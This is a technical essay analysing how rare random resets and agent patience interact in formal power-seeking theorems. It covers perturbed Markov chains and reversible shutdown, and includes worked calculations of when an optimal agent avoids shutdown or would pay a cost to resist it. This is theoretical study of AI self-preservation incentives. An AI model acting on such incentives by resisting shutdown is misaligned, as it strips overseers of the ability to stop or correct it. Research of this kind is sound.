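# Small random disturbances and very patient agents in power-seeking theorems

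## Two states with rare switching between them

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about which actions are optimal for an agent across many possible reward functions, the rules that assign a reward to each state. Some of these theorems concern agents so patient that only long-run average reward matters, and they count the outcomes in which such an agent can settle for good. Rare random disturbances, or noise, can move an agent out of an outcome and so merge outcomes that were separate. The conclusions can then depend on whether one first lets the agent's patience grow without limit or first lets the noise go to zero.

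The order of these two limits matters even in an environment with two states and no choices. The agent stays in its current state unless noise moves it to the other one, which happens at each step with probability ε, the escape probability. The escape time is 1/ε steps. Without noise, each state is its own recurrent class, meaning a set of states that the agent never leaves once inside and keeps visiting forever. With any noise, however little, the two states form a single recurrent class.

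Theorems about very patient agents use the long-run share of time an agent spends in each state. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) calls an agent's rule for choosing actions its policy, and defines a policy's visit distribution as the probability of being in each state at step t, weighted by γ^t and summed over all steps. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies reward for each step of delay. Multiplying the sum by 1−γ turns it into shares that add up to 1, and the recurrent state distribution (RSD) is the limit of these shares as γ goes to 1. Without noise, an agent that starts in state 1 has an RSD with all its time in state 1. With noise, its RSD is split equally between the two states, whichever state it starts in.

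Derivations below that carry no source's name are original ones from published definitions, with a check wherever a published result allows one.

### The discounted share of time

Let q(t) be the probability that an agent which started in state 1 is there at step t. It is there at the next step if it was there and stayed, or was away and switched back, so q(t+1) = (1−ε)q(t) + ε(1−q(t)). Subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives q(t+1) − 1/2 = (1−2ε)(q(t) − 1/2). Each step therefore shrinks the distance from 1/2 by the same factor, and since q(0) = 1,

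q(t) = 1/2 + (1/2)(1−2ε)^t.

Weighting step t by (1−γ)γ^t and summing the geometric series gives the discounted share of time in the starting state:

share = 1/2 + (1/2)(1−γ)/(1−γ+2γε).

At ε = 0 the share is 1, as expected. At ε = 1 the agent switches states at every step and the share is 1/(1+γ), which matches the visit distribution that Turner and colleagues give for an agent alternating between two states.

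The formula becomes easier to read in terms of the horizon ratio ρ = ε/(1−γ). This is the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), roughly the number of steps ahead that still count for the agent, divided by the escape time. Dividing through by 1−γ gives (1+γρ)/(1+2γρ) exactly, and for γ close to 1

share ≈ (1+ρ)/(1+2ρ).

The approximation is too low by at most about (1−γ)/8. The table uses an effective horizon of 10,000 steps (γ = 0.9999), where the exact and approximate values agree to four decimal places.

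| Horizon ratio ρ | Escape time (steps) | Share of time in the starting state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 0.9902 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.6667 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5025 |

The change from "stays put" to "half and half" is gradual. The share falls to 0.95 at ρ ≈ 0.056 and to 0.55 at ρ = 4.5, where the horizon is 81 times as long.

In the patience-first order, γ goes to 1 while ε stays fixed, so the second term vanishes and the share is 1/2. This value doesn't depend on ε, so letting ε go to 0 afterwards doesn't change it. In the noise-first order, ε goes to 0 while γ stays fixed, so the fraction becomes 1 and the share is 1 for every γ. Both limits are correct, but the first describes agents whose horizons are longer than the escape time, and the second describes agents whose horizons are shorter.

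Turner and colleagues prove that POWER, their measure of how much optimal value an agent can get from a state on average over reward functions, is Lipschitz continuous in γ up to and including γ = 1. They infer that an action which leads to strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1 also does so at discount factors sufficiently close to 1. This is correct for a fixed environment, but how close γ must be to 1 depends on the environment. The share computed above is also continuous in γ, and its slope at γ = 1 is −1/(4ε), which is −250,000 when the escape probability ε is one in a million. Here, "sufficiently close to 1" means that 1−γ is small compared with ε, so that the agent's horizon covers many escapes.

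### When noise and impatience shrink together

Nothing forces one limit to finish before the other begins. Jaffuel and Oliu-Barton (2013), in *Occupation measures arising in finite stochastic games*, met the joint problem in two-player zero-sum games, where the players' good strategies themselves vary with the discount rate λ = 1−γ. The transition probabilities that those strategies produce then vary with λ too. Their simplest example is the two-state chain with switching probability λ^a, for a fixed power a. As λ goes to 0 there are three regimes:

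| Power a | Share in the starting state | Share in the other state |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| exactly 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| above 1 | 1 | 0 |

The formula for the share gives the same results, because setting ε = λ^a makes the horizon ratio λ^(a−1). As λ goes to 0, that ratio grows without bound if a is below 1, stays at 1 if a equals 1, and goes to 0 if a is above 1.

The 2/3 can also be derived directly. Jaffuel and Oliu-Barton measure time in units of the effective horizon. In the limit, the first t units carry a fraction 1−e^(−t) of the total weight. At a = 1, the probability of being in the starting state after t units is 1/2 + (1/2)e^(−2t). Averaging this with weight e^(−t) gives 1/2 + (1/2)(1/3) = 2/3.

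If the switching probability is cλ with c > 0, the limit is (1+c)/(1+2c), which equals 2/3 when c = 1 and can take any value strictly between 1/2 and 1. Jaffuel and Oliu-Barton prove a general formula that gives the same limit. It covers chains with any finite number of states, provided that each transition probability behaves like a constant times a power of λ. Roughly, transitions much more frequent than the discount rate average out inside groups of states, and movements between groups can be ignored if they are much rarer than the discount rate. Those of the same order as the discount rate remain in the limit as a continuous-time random process between the groups.

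The regimes describe a limit, and convergence to it can be slow. With a = 1.1 and a horizon of 10,000 steps, the limiting share is 1, but the horizon ratio ρ is still 0.40 and the actual share is 0.78. With a = 0.9 and the same horizon, the limiting share is 1/2 and the actual share is 0.58. When the agent's horizon and the environment's noise level are both fixed, ρ is the number to use, and the exponent a is of little help.

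Probability theorists call this behaviour metastability. In *Metastable distributions of Markov chains with rare transitions*, Freidlin and Koralov (2016) let the noise shrink and the observation time grow together. They show that, under mild conditions on how the transition rates compare, the possible ways of taking this joint limit fall into finitely many domains. Each domain has its own limiting distribution, which may depend on where the chain started. For the two-state chain, the escape time separates the domains.

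### Schweitzer's criterion

Many small disturbances are harmless, and an exact test identifies them. P(ε) is the matrix of transition probabilities under a fixed policy, and L(ε) is the matrix whose rows give the long-run share of time spent in each state from each starting state. Schweitzer showed in 1968 that a perturbation calculus for chains with several recurrent classes exists if and only if the change neither alters the number of classes nor intermixes them. *Continuity properties of regularly perturbed fundamental matrices* (Ejov, Filar and Spieksma, 2006) restates the result in terms of L(ε), which converges to L(0) exactly when P(ε) for small ε has as many recurrent classes as P(0). Perturbations that pass this test are called regular, and the rest are called singular.

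*Singular Perturbations of Markov Chains and Decision Processes*, by Avrachenkov, Filar and Haviv, illustrates the failure with Schweitzer's two-state example, which is the example here with switching probability ε/2. For every positive ε, however small, all entries of L(ε) are 1/2, so the matrix has rank 1. At ε = 0 it is the identity matrix, which has rank 2.

The rank explains why counting recurrent classes suffices. A long-run matrix L satisfies L·L = L, since averaging over the long run a second time changes nothing. L is therefore a projection, so the sum of its diagonal entries equals its rank, which is the number of recurrent classes. If L(ε) converges to L(0) as ε goes to 0, the diagonal sums converge too. These sums are whole numbers, so they must be equal for small enough ε, which means the two chains have the same number of recurrent classes.

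For the converse, suppose that the number of classes stays the same, and let B be any limit point of L(ε) as ε goes to 0. Taking the limit in L(ε)P(ε) = P(ε)L(ε) = L(ε) gives BP(0) = P(0)B = B, and averaging over time gives BL(0) = L(0)B = B. So the range of B lies inside the range of L(0), and the kernel of B contains the kernel of L(0). Since B is a projection with the same rank as L(0), the two have the same range and the same kernel, so B = L(0).

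The test does not depend on the size of the disturbance. Ejov and colleagues give two examples using one chain with several recurrent classes. In the first, the agent stays where it is with an extra probability ε at each step. This disturbance is regular, because pausing does not let the agent reach any new states. In the second, the agent jumps with probability ε to a state drawn uniformly from all states. This disturbance is singular for every positive ε, because the agent can now move from any class to any other. A small disturbance cannot raise the number of recurrent classes, because transitions that were possible before remain possible, so each recurrent class of the disturbed chain contains at least one of the original classes.

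Singular disturbances pose a difficulty for the average-reward versions of the power-seeking theorems. These versions compare sets of RSDs, and a singular disturbance can remove some RSDs entirely, however rarely it acts.

### The interchange theorem

The question of swapping the two limits has a published theorem of its own, though it concerns a different matrix from L. Ejov and colleagues study

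U(γ, ε) = Σ γ^t (P(ε) − L(ε))^t, summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Apart from its first term, U is the sum of the chain's deviations from its long-run shares, discounted by γ. As γ goes to 1, U tends to the fundamental matrix Z(ε) = (I − P(ε) + L(ε))^(−1), where I is the identity matrix. Probabilists use Z to compute how long a chain takes to reach a state. The theorem, which also appears in the journal version, *On regularly perturbed fundamental matrices* (2007), is that taking γ to 1 and ε to 0 one after the other, in either order, gives a finite limit of U if and only if the perturbation is regular. Both orders then give Z(0).

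The link to shares of time is an identity that follows from the definitions:

normalised visit distributions = γL(ε) + (1−γ)U(γ, ε).

If the perturbation is regular, U tends to the finite matrix Z(0) whichever limit is taken first, so the second term, which has a factor of 1−γ, tends to zero. The first term tends to L(0) in either order by Schweitzer's criterion. Both orders of limits therefore give the noiseless RSDs.

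In the singular case, the first term converges to M, the limit of L(ε) as the noise vanishes, and M differs from L(0). In the noise-first order, the visit distributions must still converge to L(0), so the second term has to supply the difference L(0) − M. Because its factor 1−γ goes to 0, U must grow in proportion to the effective horizon. Ejov and colleagues derive an expression for U with this growth, which contains the term γ/(1−γ) times L(0) − M. In the patience-first order, U grows because the chain's distribution depends on its starting class for a long time, of order 1/ε in the two-state case.

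In this environment, the entry of U for the starting state is 1/2 + (1/2)/(1−γ+2γε). Taking γ → 1 first gives 1/2 + 1/(4ε), which goes to infinity as ε → 0. Taking ε → 0 first gives 1/2 + 1/(2(1−γ)), which goes to infinity as γ → 1. The limit is therefore infinite in both orders, even though the share of time spent in the starting state tends to 1/2 in the first order and 1 in the second. The theorem is easy to misread as a direct statement about these shares.

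The two limits also do not always agree in the singular case. In a three-state example from the same paper, noise moves the agent around a cycle from state 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. The entry for states 1 and 2 tends to 1/3 in the patience-first order and to minus infinity in the noise-first order.

The theorem covers one Markov chain, and hence one fixed policy, whereas an agent's optimal policy may change with γ and ε. Suppose the agent must first choose between entering state 1 of the noisy pair and entering a third state that it can never leave, even under noise. State 1 pays 1 per step, state 2 pays 0 and the third state pays 0.6. Entering the pair is worth (1+ρ)/(1+2ρ) per step, which exceeds 0.6 as long as ρ is below 2 (strictly, as long as γρ is). The noise-first agent therefore enters the pair, and the patience-first agent enters the third state. The optimal choice changes when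 the horizon is twice the escape time. That factor of two depends on the rewards, so no theorem about U could supply it.

If the disturbance is regular for every policy, the share of time each policy spends in each state has the same limit in both orders. Because a finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, the best achievable value also has the same limit in both orders. The policy that achieves it can still change abruptly if two policies are exactly tied without the disturbance.

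### A bound for short horizons

The noise should hardly affect an agent whose horizon is much shorter than the escape time, whether the disturbance is regular or singular. A standard argument makes this precise without counting classes. If, under a fixed policy, the noise changes each row of the transition matrix by at most δ, measured by the sum of the absolute changes in its entries, then the normalised visit distributions change by at most γδ/(1−γ), measured the same way. For the two-state chain, δ = 2ε, because the row (1, 0) becomes (1−ε, ε).

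Let p(t) and r(t) be the distributions over states at step t, as row vectors, without and with noise, and let P and R be the two transition matrices. Then

p(t+1) − r(t+1) = (p(t) − r(t))P + r(t)(P − R).

Multiplying by a transition matrix never increases the total absolute size of a vector, so the first term is no larger than the difference at step t. The second term is an average of row changes, so it is at most δ. Since both processes start from the same state, the difference after t steps is at most tδ. Weighting this bound by (1−γ)γ^t and summing over t gives (1−γ)δ · γ/(1−γ)² = γδ/(1−γ).

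The drift bound of tδ appears in Lobel and Parr's *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024). The simulation lemma is the classical bound on the error in an agent's value estimates when its model of the environment is slightly wrong. Reinforcement-learning theorists still rely on it. For example, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves a version and cites Lobel and Parr on its tightness.

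Lobel and Parr object that the linear bound keeps adding δ at every step, and so ends up misplacing more probability than there is. They track instead how much the two distributions still overlap, which is at least (1−δ/2)^t after t steps. Carried over to visit distributions, their argument replaces γδ/(1−γ) by γδ/(1−γ+γδ/2), which never exceeds 2, the largest difference that two distributions can have. For the two-state chain, with γ close to 1, the numbers are these:

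| Horizon ratio ρ | Actual difference | Overlap bound | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0196 | 0.0198 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 1.98 | 200 |

Either bound works equally well for short horizons, but the linear bound is uninformative once ρ reaches 1. The overlap bound remains above the actual difference because a second switch in the two-state chain undoes the first. Lobel and Parr show that their bound is exact for a one-way leak, in which the agent moves from state 1 to state 2 and never returns. The share of time in state 1 is then 1/(1+γρ), or about one half at ρ = 1. They point out that such a leak acts just like extra discounting, with γ(1−ε) in place of γ.

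The short-horizon bound, unlike the interchange theorem, has consequences for agents that choose their actions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the bound on the rows holds for every action, a policy's normalised value changes by at most half the change in its visit distribution. Taking the best policy for each reward function and averaging over reward functions shows that the POWER of any state changes by at most δ/(2(1−γ)), which equals ρ when δ = 2ε. Lobel and Parr note that an agent that plans in the wrong model and acts in the right one loses at most twice the error in value. By the linear bound, an agent that ignores the noise therefore loses at most 2ρ of normalised reward, or 0.02 when ρ = 0.01. It may still act differently from an agent that accounts for the noise, because the noise can change which of two nearly tied actions is better. The section on the video game Pac-Man estimates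 how many reward functions have such near ties.

### The window

Noise has little effect on the agent's behaviour over a short horizon, but the noiseless RSD describes only long-run behaviour. It therefore approximates the agent's visits well when the horizon is long enough for the agent to reach a state and settle there, but still short compared with the time to escape.

Suppose that a policy walks for k steps and then stays in one state, and that noise changes each transition row by at most 2ε. Without noise, the discounted share of time in the destination is γ^k, so the visit distribution differs from the RSD by 2(1−γ^k), which is at most 2k(1−γ). Noise adds at most 2ε/(1−γ). Writing H for the effective horizon,

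total difference from the noiseless RSD ≤ 2k/H + 2εH.

As the horizon H grows, the first term shrinks and the second grows. Their sum is smallest at H = √(k/ε), where it equals 4√(kε). With a walk of 10 steps and an escape probability of one in a million, the best horizon is about 3,200 steps and the difference is at most 0.013. If the escape probability is one in a hundred, the best horizon is about 32 steps and the bound is 1.26, which guarantees very little because the difference can't exceed 2 anyway. There is a range of horizons where the bound is small only if the walk is much shorter than the escape time, and making the agent more patient cannot create one.

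If the destination is a region of several states, the time to settle includes the mixing time, which is how long the agent needs to spread its visits over the region in their long-run proportions. Freidlin and Koralov give conditions under which, beyond a characteristic time, the proportions reach their long-run values and the probability of a sizeable deviation falls exponentially. Tifenbach notes, in a thesis on nearly uncoupled Markov chains, that an agent in a region with escape probability at most ε per step remains there for s steps with probability at least (1−ε)^s. For ε = 0.00001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 99%. Noise of several very different sizes can produce several windows, each with its own set of merged regions, as in control problems with several time scales.

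In practice, we seldom know that an escape probability is exactly zero. Avrachenkov and colleagues motivate perturbation theory partly by noting that transition probabilities are usually estimated with some error. If we watch a region for n independent steps and see no escape, escape probabilities up to about 3/n are still compatible with this at the 95% level, because (1−3/n)^n is about 0.05. After a million steps without an escape, ε could still be 0.000003, and keeping ρ at or below 0.01 would then require an effective horizon of at most about 3,300 steps. We could not tell from the same observations whether the region has an exit that matters to an agent with a horizon of ten million steps.

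## A shutdown that is occasionally reversed

Turner and colleagues model shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent cannot leave. In practice, an operator may switch the agent back on. Even if this happens very rarely, the shutdown state is no longer a recurrent class of its own, and the set of RSDs changes.

The three-outcome environment has a start state, two running states A and B, and a shutdown state ∅. From the start the agent moves to A, B or ∅, and it never returns to the start. From A or B it can stay, move to the other running state or enter ∅. In ∅ its actions have no effect. At each step it stays there with probability 1−ε and returns to A with probability ε, so a shutdown lasts 1/ε steps on average. A, B and ∅ each give a fixed reward per step, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Let M be the larger of the rewards at A and B, and let r be the reward at ∅, which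 may be high if the agent's objective happens to be better met when it is off.

### The loss from one shutdown

Suppose that M is above r. An agent in the better running state stays there, so its value V satisfies V = M + γV. An agent in ∅ collects r and is then either still in ∅ or running again, so its value S satisfies

S = r + γ(1−ε)S + γεV.

Splitting γV into γ(1−ε)V + γεV and subtracting the second equation from the first gives V − S = (M−r) + γ(1−ε)(V−S), and therefore

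V − S = (M−r)/(1−γ(1−ε)).

The derivation assumes the agent returns directly to the better running state. If that state is B, the agent must spend one step in A first, which adds less than one unit of reward to the loss.

At ε = 0 the loss is (M−r)/(1−γ), the reward difference multiplied by the effective horizon. As γ goes to 1 with ε fixed, the loss approaches (M−r)/ε, the reward difference multiplied by the average length of a shutdown. In between, the loss is the reward difference multiplied by a number of steps that is always less than the shorter of these two durations, but more than about half of it. The possibility that a shutdown is reversed acts as extra discounting, as in Lobel and Parr's one-way leak.

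### Normalised and total stakes

POWER is defined from the same values, but normalised. Turner and colleagues take the optimal value of a state, subtract the reward the agent collects there at the first step, multiply by (1−γ)/γ and average over reward functions. For ∅, where the agent has no choices and the average reward is 1/2, this gives

POWER(∅) = (1−γ)/2 + γ(1−ε)POWER(∅) + γε POWER(A).

Subtracting both sides from POWER(A) and solving for the difference yields

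POWER(A) − POWER(∅) = (1−γ)(POWER(A) − 1/2)/(1−γ+γε).

This is exact. If shutdown is permanent, the agent in A can reach each of the three states in one step and stay there. Turner and colleagues prove that the POWER of such a state is the average of the highest reward, which is 3/4 for three uniform draws. With ε above 0, POWER(A) is lower by at most ε/8, because an agent that prefers ∅ cannot stay there without interruption. The gap is therefore very close to

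(1/4)(1−γ)/(1−γ+γε),

or (1/4)/(1+ρ) for γ near 1, where ρ is the horizon ratio. With ε = 0.0001, so that a shutdown lasts 10,000 steps on average, the numbers are these:

| Discount factor γ | Horizon ratio ρ | POWER gap | Total reward lost if M−r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.248 | 50 |
| 0.9999 | 1 | 0.125 | 2,500 |
| 0.999999 | 100 | 0.0025 | 4,950 |

From the top row to the bottom, the POWER gap shrinks by a factor of 100 while the total loss grows by a factor of 100. The total loss levels off at 5,000 because the shutdown eventually ends, but the POWER gap is that loss divided by the horizon, which keeps growing. The agent in the first row expects to be off for practically its whole 100-step horizon, while the agent in the last row expects to be off for about 1% of its million-step horizon.

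Turner and colleagues show that if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most 1−γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. This provides a second check on the exact formula above, which gives a difference of at most (1−γ)/(1−γ+γε). At ε = 1, where the agent leaves ∅ after one step, the two bounds are equal.

The gap goes to 0 in the patience-first order and to 1/4 in the noise-first order. A very patient agent can still have a strong reason to avoid shutdown when the limit is 0. An agent chooses between two actions by comparing their values, and multiplying both values by 1−γ does not change which is larger. A small normalised difference can still be thousands of units of reward. Turner and colleagues warn against inferring behaviour from POWER. They give an environment where one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal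 with probability only 1/3 when rewards are independent and uniform.

### Where the argument about terminal states breaks

Turner and colleagues base their conclusion about shutdown on a corollary about states in which an agent could stay forever. For any such state, if the agent can also reach another, then for most reward functions it is average-optimal to end up somewhere other than the first state. A policy is average-optimal if it maximises long-run average reward, which ignores anything temporary. In these theorems, a claim holds for "most reward functions" if it holds for at least half of the versions of each reward function that one gets by permuting which state gets which reward, with ties left out.

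A robot that idles in the centre of a room is in a state where it could stay forever. The corollary implies that average-optimal robots tend not to remain on that spot, but they may well drive across it. For shutdown, Turner and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that average-optimal policies tend to avoid the state completely. They reason that a terminal state gives no access to other outcomes, so an agent that ends up elsewhere can never have entered it.

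This step fails for every ε above 0. The agent can enter ∅ from the start state, wait to be switched on, and go from A to whichever running state it prefers. Its long-run average reward is M, the same as if it had gone there directly. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives the general reason, which is that reward gathered in finite time does not affect the average. A shutdown that ends with probability 1 is finite in this sense, even if it lasts ten billion steps.

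The agent can now get from each of A, B and ∅ to the other two, so the best achievable average reward is the same from all three, and every first move is average-optimal for every reward function. With a permanent shutdown, entering ∅ would be average-optimal for only a third of reward functions, those with r at least as high as M. Grand-Clément and Petrik observe that most recent algorithms for average-optimal policies need strong assumptions about the environment, partly to ensure that the average reward is the same from every state. Where that holds, entering shutdown and avoiding it are equally good by average reward.

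The corollary's formal premise also fails. It requires an RSD that puts all of the agent's time in ∅, and none exists when ε > 0. A policy that always returns to ∅ spends 1/(1+ε) of its time there and ε/(1+ε) in A. The more general theorem behind the corollary requires one set of RSDs to contain a relabelled copy of another, with the same shares of time assigned to different states. No relabelling turns this distribution into one that puts all of the agent's time in A or in B, so that theorem doesn't apply either. Turner and colleagues expected this kind of problem, writing that irregular randomness can make the theorem's similarity requirement hard to satisfy. They leave RSD sets that are only "almost similar" to future work.

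The conclusion about long-run behaviour still holds, but it now requires the direct calculation. Whenever M is above r, which happens for two thirds of reward functions, an average-optimal agent eventually leaves ∅ for good. The theory of average reward doesn't determine whether the agent enters ∅ first.

### Blackwell-optimal policies still avoid shutdown

A Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1, so temporary losses still matter. When M exceeds r, the loss V − S from entering ∅ is positive at every discount factor below 1, so every Blackwell-optimal policy avoids ∅.

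Three independent uniform rewards are equally likely to be in any order, so M is above r with probability 2/3. The same share holds for each reward function separately, because four of the six ways to assign three different rewards to A, B and ∅ put the highest reward on a running state. Avoiding shutdown is therefore Blackwell-optimal for most reward functions in the theorems' sense. The exact share is larger than 2/3 by about ε/6, since an agent that gets only slightly more reward in ∅ than in B may settle in B to avoid the interruptions in A.

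Grand-Clément and Petrik note that every Blackwell-optimal policy is average-optimal but that the converse can fail. It fails for a reversible shutdown. Turner and colleagues use two notions of optimality at γ = 1, the limit of the optimal policies as γ goes to 1 (Blackwell optimality) and average optimality, and leave the connection between them to future work. If shutdown is permanent, entering ∅ is optimal for a third of reward functions under both notions. If it is reversible, entering ∅ is still Blackwell-optimal for about a third of reward functions but average-optimal for 100% of them.

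Turner (2022) writes in the abstract of *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that "most reward functions have optimal policies which avoid deactivation". How strong this informal claim is depends on what "optimal" means. If it means Blackwell-optimal, the claim holds here in a strong sense, because the same reward functions have no optimal policy that accepts shutdown. If it means average-optimal, the claim is still literally true, but it no longer gives a reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown, because each of those reward functions also has an optimal policy that enters shutdown first.

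A criterion weaker than Blackwell optimality is enough to make the agent avoid shutdown again. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) describes a policy's bias, which is the total amount by which its rewards exceed or fall short of its long-run average. Bias separates policies that have the same average but different rewards along the way. An agent that passes through ∅ falls short by M−r at each step of the shutdown, or by (M−r)/ε in total. An agent that goes directly to the better running state has no shortfall, so breaking ties by bias rules out shutdown whenever M is above r.

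Numerical error can hide the same loss. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that when γ is extremely close to 1, finite precision may prevent an algorithm from finding Blackwell-optimal policies. It recommends a discount factor that is high but not too close to 1. In this environment, the loss is a fraction (1−r/M)/(1+γρ) of the total value. At ρ = 100 this is below 1%, which a computer can easily detect. At a horizon ratio of a billion it is below one part in a billion, and single-precision arithmetic would treat the two first moves as tied. An agent could then enter shutdown even though avoiding it is optimal under its exact objective.

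### When resisting pays

So far, avoiding shutdown has cost nothing. Now suppose that an operator is about to shut the agent down, and that the agent can prevent this by paying a one-time cost c as it leaves the start state. If it resists, it is worth −c + γV from then on. If it accepts, it is worth γS. Resisting therefore pays when

c < γ(M−r)/(1−γ(1−ε)).

As γ goes to 1, the right-hand side rises to (M−r)/ε and never exceeds it. If shutdown were permanent, there would be no such limit, and a patient enough agent would give up any finite amount of reward to avoid it. If M−r = 0.5 and ε = 0.0001, an agent whose shutdown is occasionally reversed would not give up 5,000 or more, however patient it is.

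Below the ceiling, the required patience increases steeply as the loss from resisting grows. If resisting loses the agent 1,000 units of reward, resisting a permanent shutdown is worthwhile once the effective horizon exceeds about 2,000 steps, and resisting the reversible one is worthwhile once it exceeds about 2,500. For a loss of 4,900, the thresholds are about 9,800 and 490,000 steps.

The share of reward functions for which resistance pays also has a simple formula. Write x for c(1−γ+γε)/γ, the reward difference at which the agent breaks even. The larger of two uniform draws has density 2m at m, and r is at least x below m with probability m−x. Integrating 2m(m−x) from x to 1 gives

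share = 2/3 − x + x³/3,

and the share is 0 once x reaches 1. For ε = 0.0001:

| Cost of resisting | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.565 | 0.665 | 0.666 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.566 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.205 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the rows for 10, 1,000 and 5,000, more patient agents resist for more reward functions, even though the POWER gap falls from 0.248 to 0.0025 over the same three discount factors. Using the gap to predict resistance would therefore wrongly suggest that more patient agents resist for fewer reward functions.

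The share of reward functions for which resisting shutdown is optimal drops below one half at x ≈ 0.168. As the agent becomes extremely patient, x approaches cε, so resisting is optimal for a majority of reward functions only if the reward lost by resisting, c, is less than about 0.168/ε, or 1,680 when ε = 0.0001. Doubling the frequency of restarts halves this threshold. These figures assume a single shutdown attempt and no noise while the agent is running. If resets can also occur in A and B, resisting protects the agent only until the next reset.

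### How close to 1 is close enough

At γ = 1, the POWER gap has about the same slope as the share of time in the two-state chain, which is −1/(4ε), or −2,500 when ε = 0.0001. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is continuous by bounding its slope with the largest value over the finitely many policies and states of one environment. No single bound covers all the environments with ε above 0, so the POWER gap can be 0 at γ = 1 for each of them but 1/4 when ε is exactly 0.

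Suppose the agent in the start state has another option, a separate region with two states, C and D. It can move between them or stay in either one, but it can never leave the region. The POWER of C is 2/3 at every discount factor, the average of the larger of two uniform draws. This matches a value that Turner and colleagues compute for a pair of this kind. At γ = 1 the POWER of ∅ is practically 3/4, because the agent will eventually regain access to A and B. Entering shutdown therefore strictly seeks more POWER than entering the separate region.

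By continuity, this also holds at discount factors sufficiently close to 1. The POWER of ∅ is about 3/4 − (1/4)/(1+γρ), which exceeds 2/3 only if γρ is above 2, so the agent's horizon must be more than twice the average length of a shutdown. That is more than 20,000 steps if the escape probability ε is 0.0001, and more than two million if it is one in a million. For any agent with a shorter horizon, the ranking at γ = 1 is the reverse of the ranking at the agent's actual discount factor.

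For optimal policies, the threshold also depends on the environment. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which the optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones, and prove that it exists in every finite environment. In the example with M−r = 0.5 and ε = 0.0001, it corresponds to a horizon of about 2,500 steps when resisting loses the agent 1,000 in reward, and about 490,000 steps when it loses the agent 4,900.

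They also prove a general upper bound that depends on the number of states, the size of the rewards, and the common denominator of the rewards and transition probabilities. For the four-state environment with a cost of 1,000 and all numbers in multiples of 0.0001, the bound guarantees Blackwell optimality only at horizons of around 10^301 steps. The bound has to cover the worst environment of that size, so it is of no practical help in deciding whether a particular agent is patient enough, which requires knowing how long that agent's shutdowns last.

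## Breakdowns and resets that no action can prevent

The restarts considered so far affect only the shutdown state. Power cuts, hardware failures and scheduled restarts can interrupt an agent in any state, and often the agent cannot affect when they happen.

Suppose that at each step, noise overrides the normal transition with probability ε and sends the agent to a random state with distribution μ, where neither ε nor μ depends on the agent's state or action. If μ always gives the shutdown state ∅, the agent eventually breaks down and never recovers. If μ always gives the start state, the noise occasionally resets the agent, even from shutdown. If μ is uniform over all states, the agent occasionally jumps to a random state.

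In all three versions, the optimal policies at discount factor γ are exactly the optimal policies of the noiseless environment at the lower discount factor γ(1−ε).

### Why the noise acts as discounting

Let r(s,a) be the reward for action a in state s, T(s'|s,a) the noiseless transition probabilities and V the optimal value with noise. The Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over a of [r(s,a) + γ(1−ε) Σ T(s'|s,a)V(s')] + γεm,

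where m is the average of V over μ. The last term sits outside the maximum because m is a single number, the same for every state and action.

Write γ' for γ(1−ε), and subtract a constant k from all values, so that W(s) = V(s) − k. Then

W(s) = max over a of [r(s,a) + γ' Σ T(s'|s,a)W(s')] + γεm − (1−γ')k.

With k = γεm/(1−γ'), the last two terms cancel, leaving the Bellman equation of the noiseless environment at discount factor γ'. That equation has only one solution, so W is the noiseless optimal value. V and W differ only by the constant k, so the same actions attain the maximum in each state. A policy is optimal exactly when it picks a maximising action in every state, so the two sets of optimal policies are identical. Averaging V = W + k over μ shows that k is γε/(1−γ) times the average of W over μ.

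After a disturbance, the agent's prospects no longer depend on where it was before, so a choice made now can affect the reward t steps ahead only if no disturbance comes first. This has probability (1−ε)^t. Multiplying it by the usual weight γ^t gives (γ(1−ε))^t.

The closest published result comes from work on planning with limited data. In *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2021) prove the equivalence for the uniform case: mixing an estimated transition matrix with a uniform matrix of weight ε gives the same optimal policy as lowering the discount factor to (1−ε)γ. Their proof also relies on the extra term being constant, so it works for any fixed μ.

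### Values and POWER

Adding a constant to all values leaves the differences between states unchanged. The total reward at stake between two states is thus the same as in the noiseless environment at γ'. Normalised values behave differently, because the noisy ones carry a factor of 1−γ and the noiseless ones a factor of 1−γ'. Normalised differences shrink by

(1−γ)/(1−γ(1−ε)) = 1/(1+γρ),

where ρ is the horizon ratio ε/(1−γ). In full, a state's normalised value with noise is a weighted average. Its own noiseless value at γ' has weight 1/(1+γρ), and the average noiseless value over μ has the remaining weight γρ/(1+γρ). With ε = 0.001 and an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, the two weights are about equal. At a horizon of a million steps, the state's own value has a weight of only about a thousandth.

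Differences in POWER shrink by the same factor times 1−ε. The extra 1−ε appears because POWER leaves out the first step's reward, which the noise cannot affect. Under eventual breakdown in the three-outcome environment, the POWER gap between A and ∅ is therefore (1/4)(1−ε)/(1+γρ). This gap goes to 0 in the patience-first order and to 1/4 in the noise-first order, as it did for the reversible shutdown.

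### What average reward can still distinguish

As γ goes to 1 with ε fixed, the weight on a state's own value goes to 0. The same formula holds for any fixed policy, so a policy's long-run average reward equals its normalised noiseless values at discount factor 1−ε, averaged over μ. How much we can infer about behaviour from this depends on μ.

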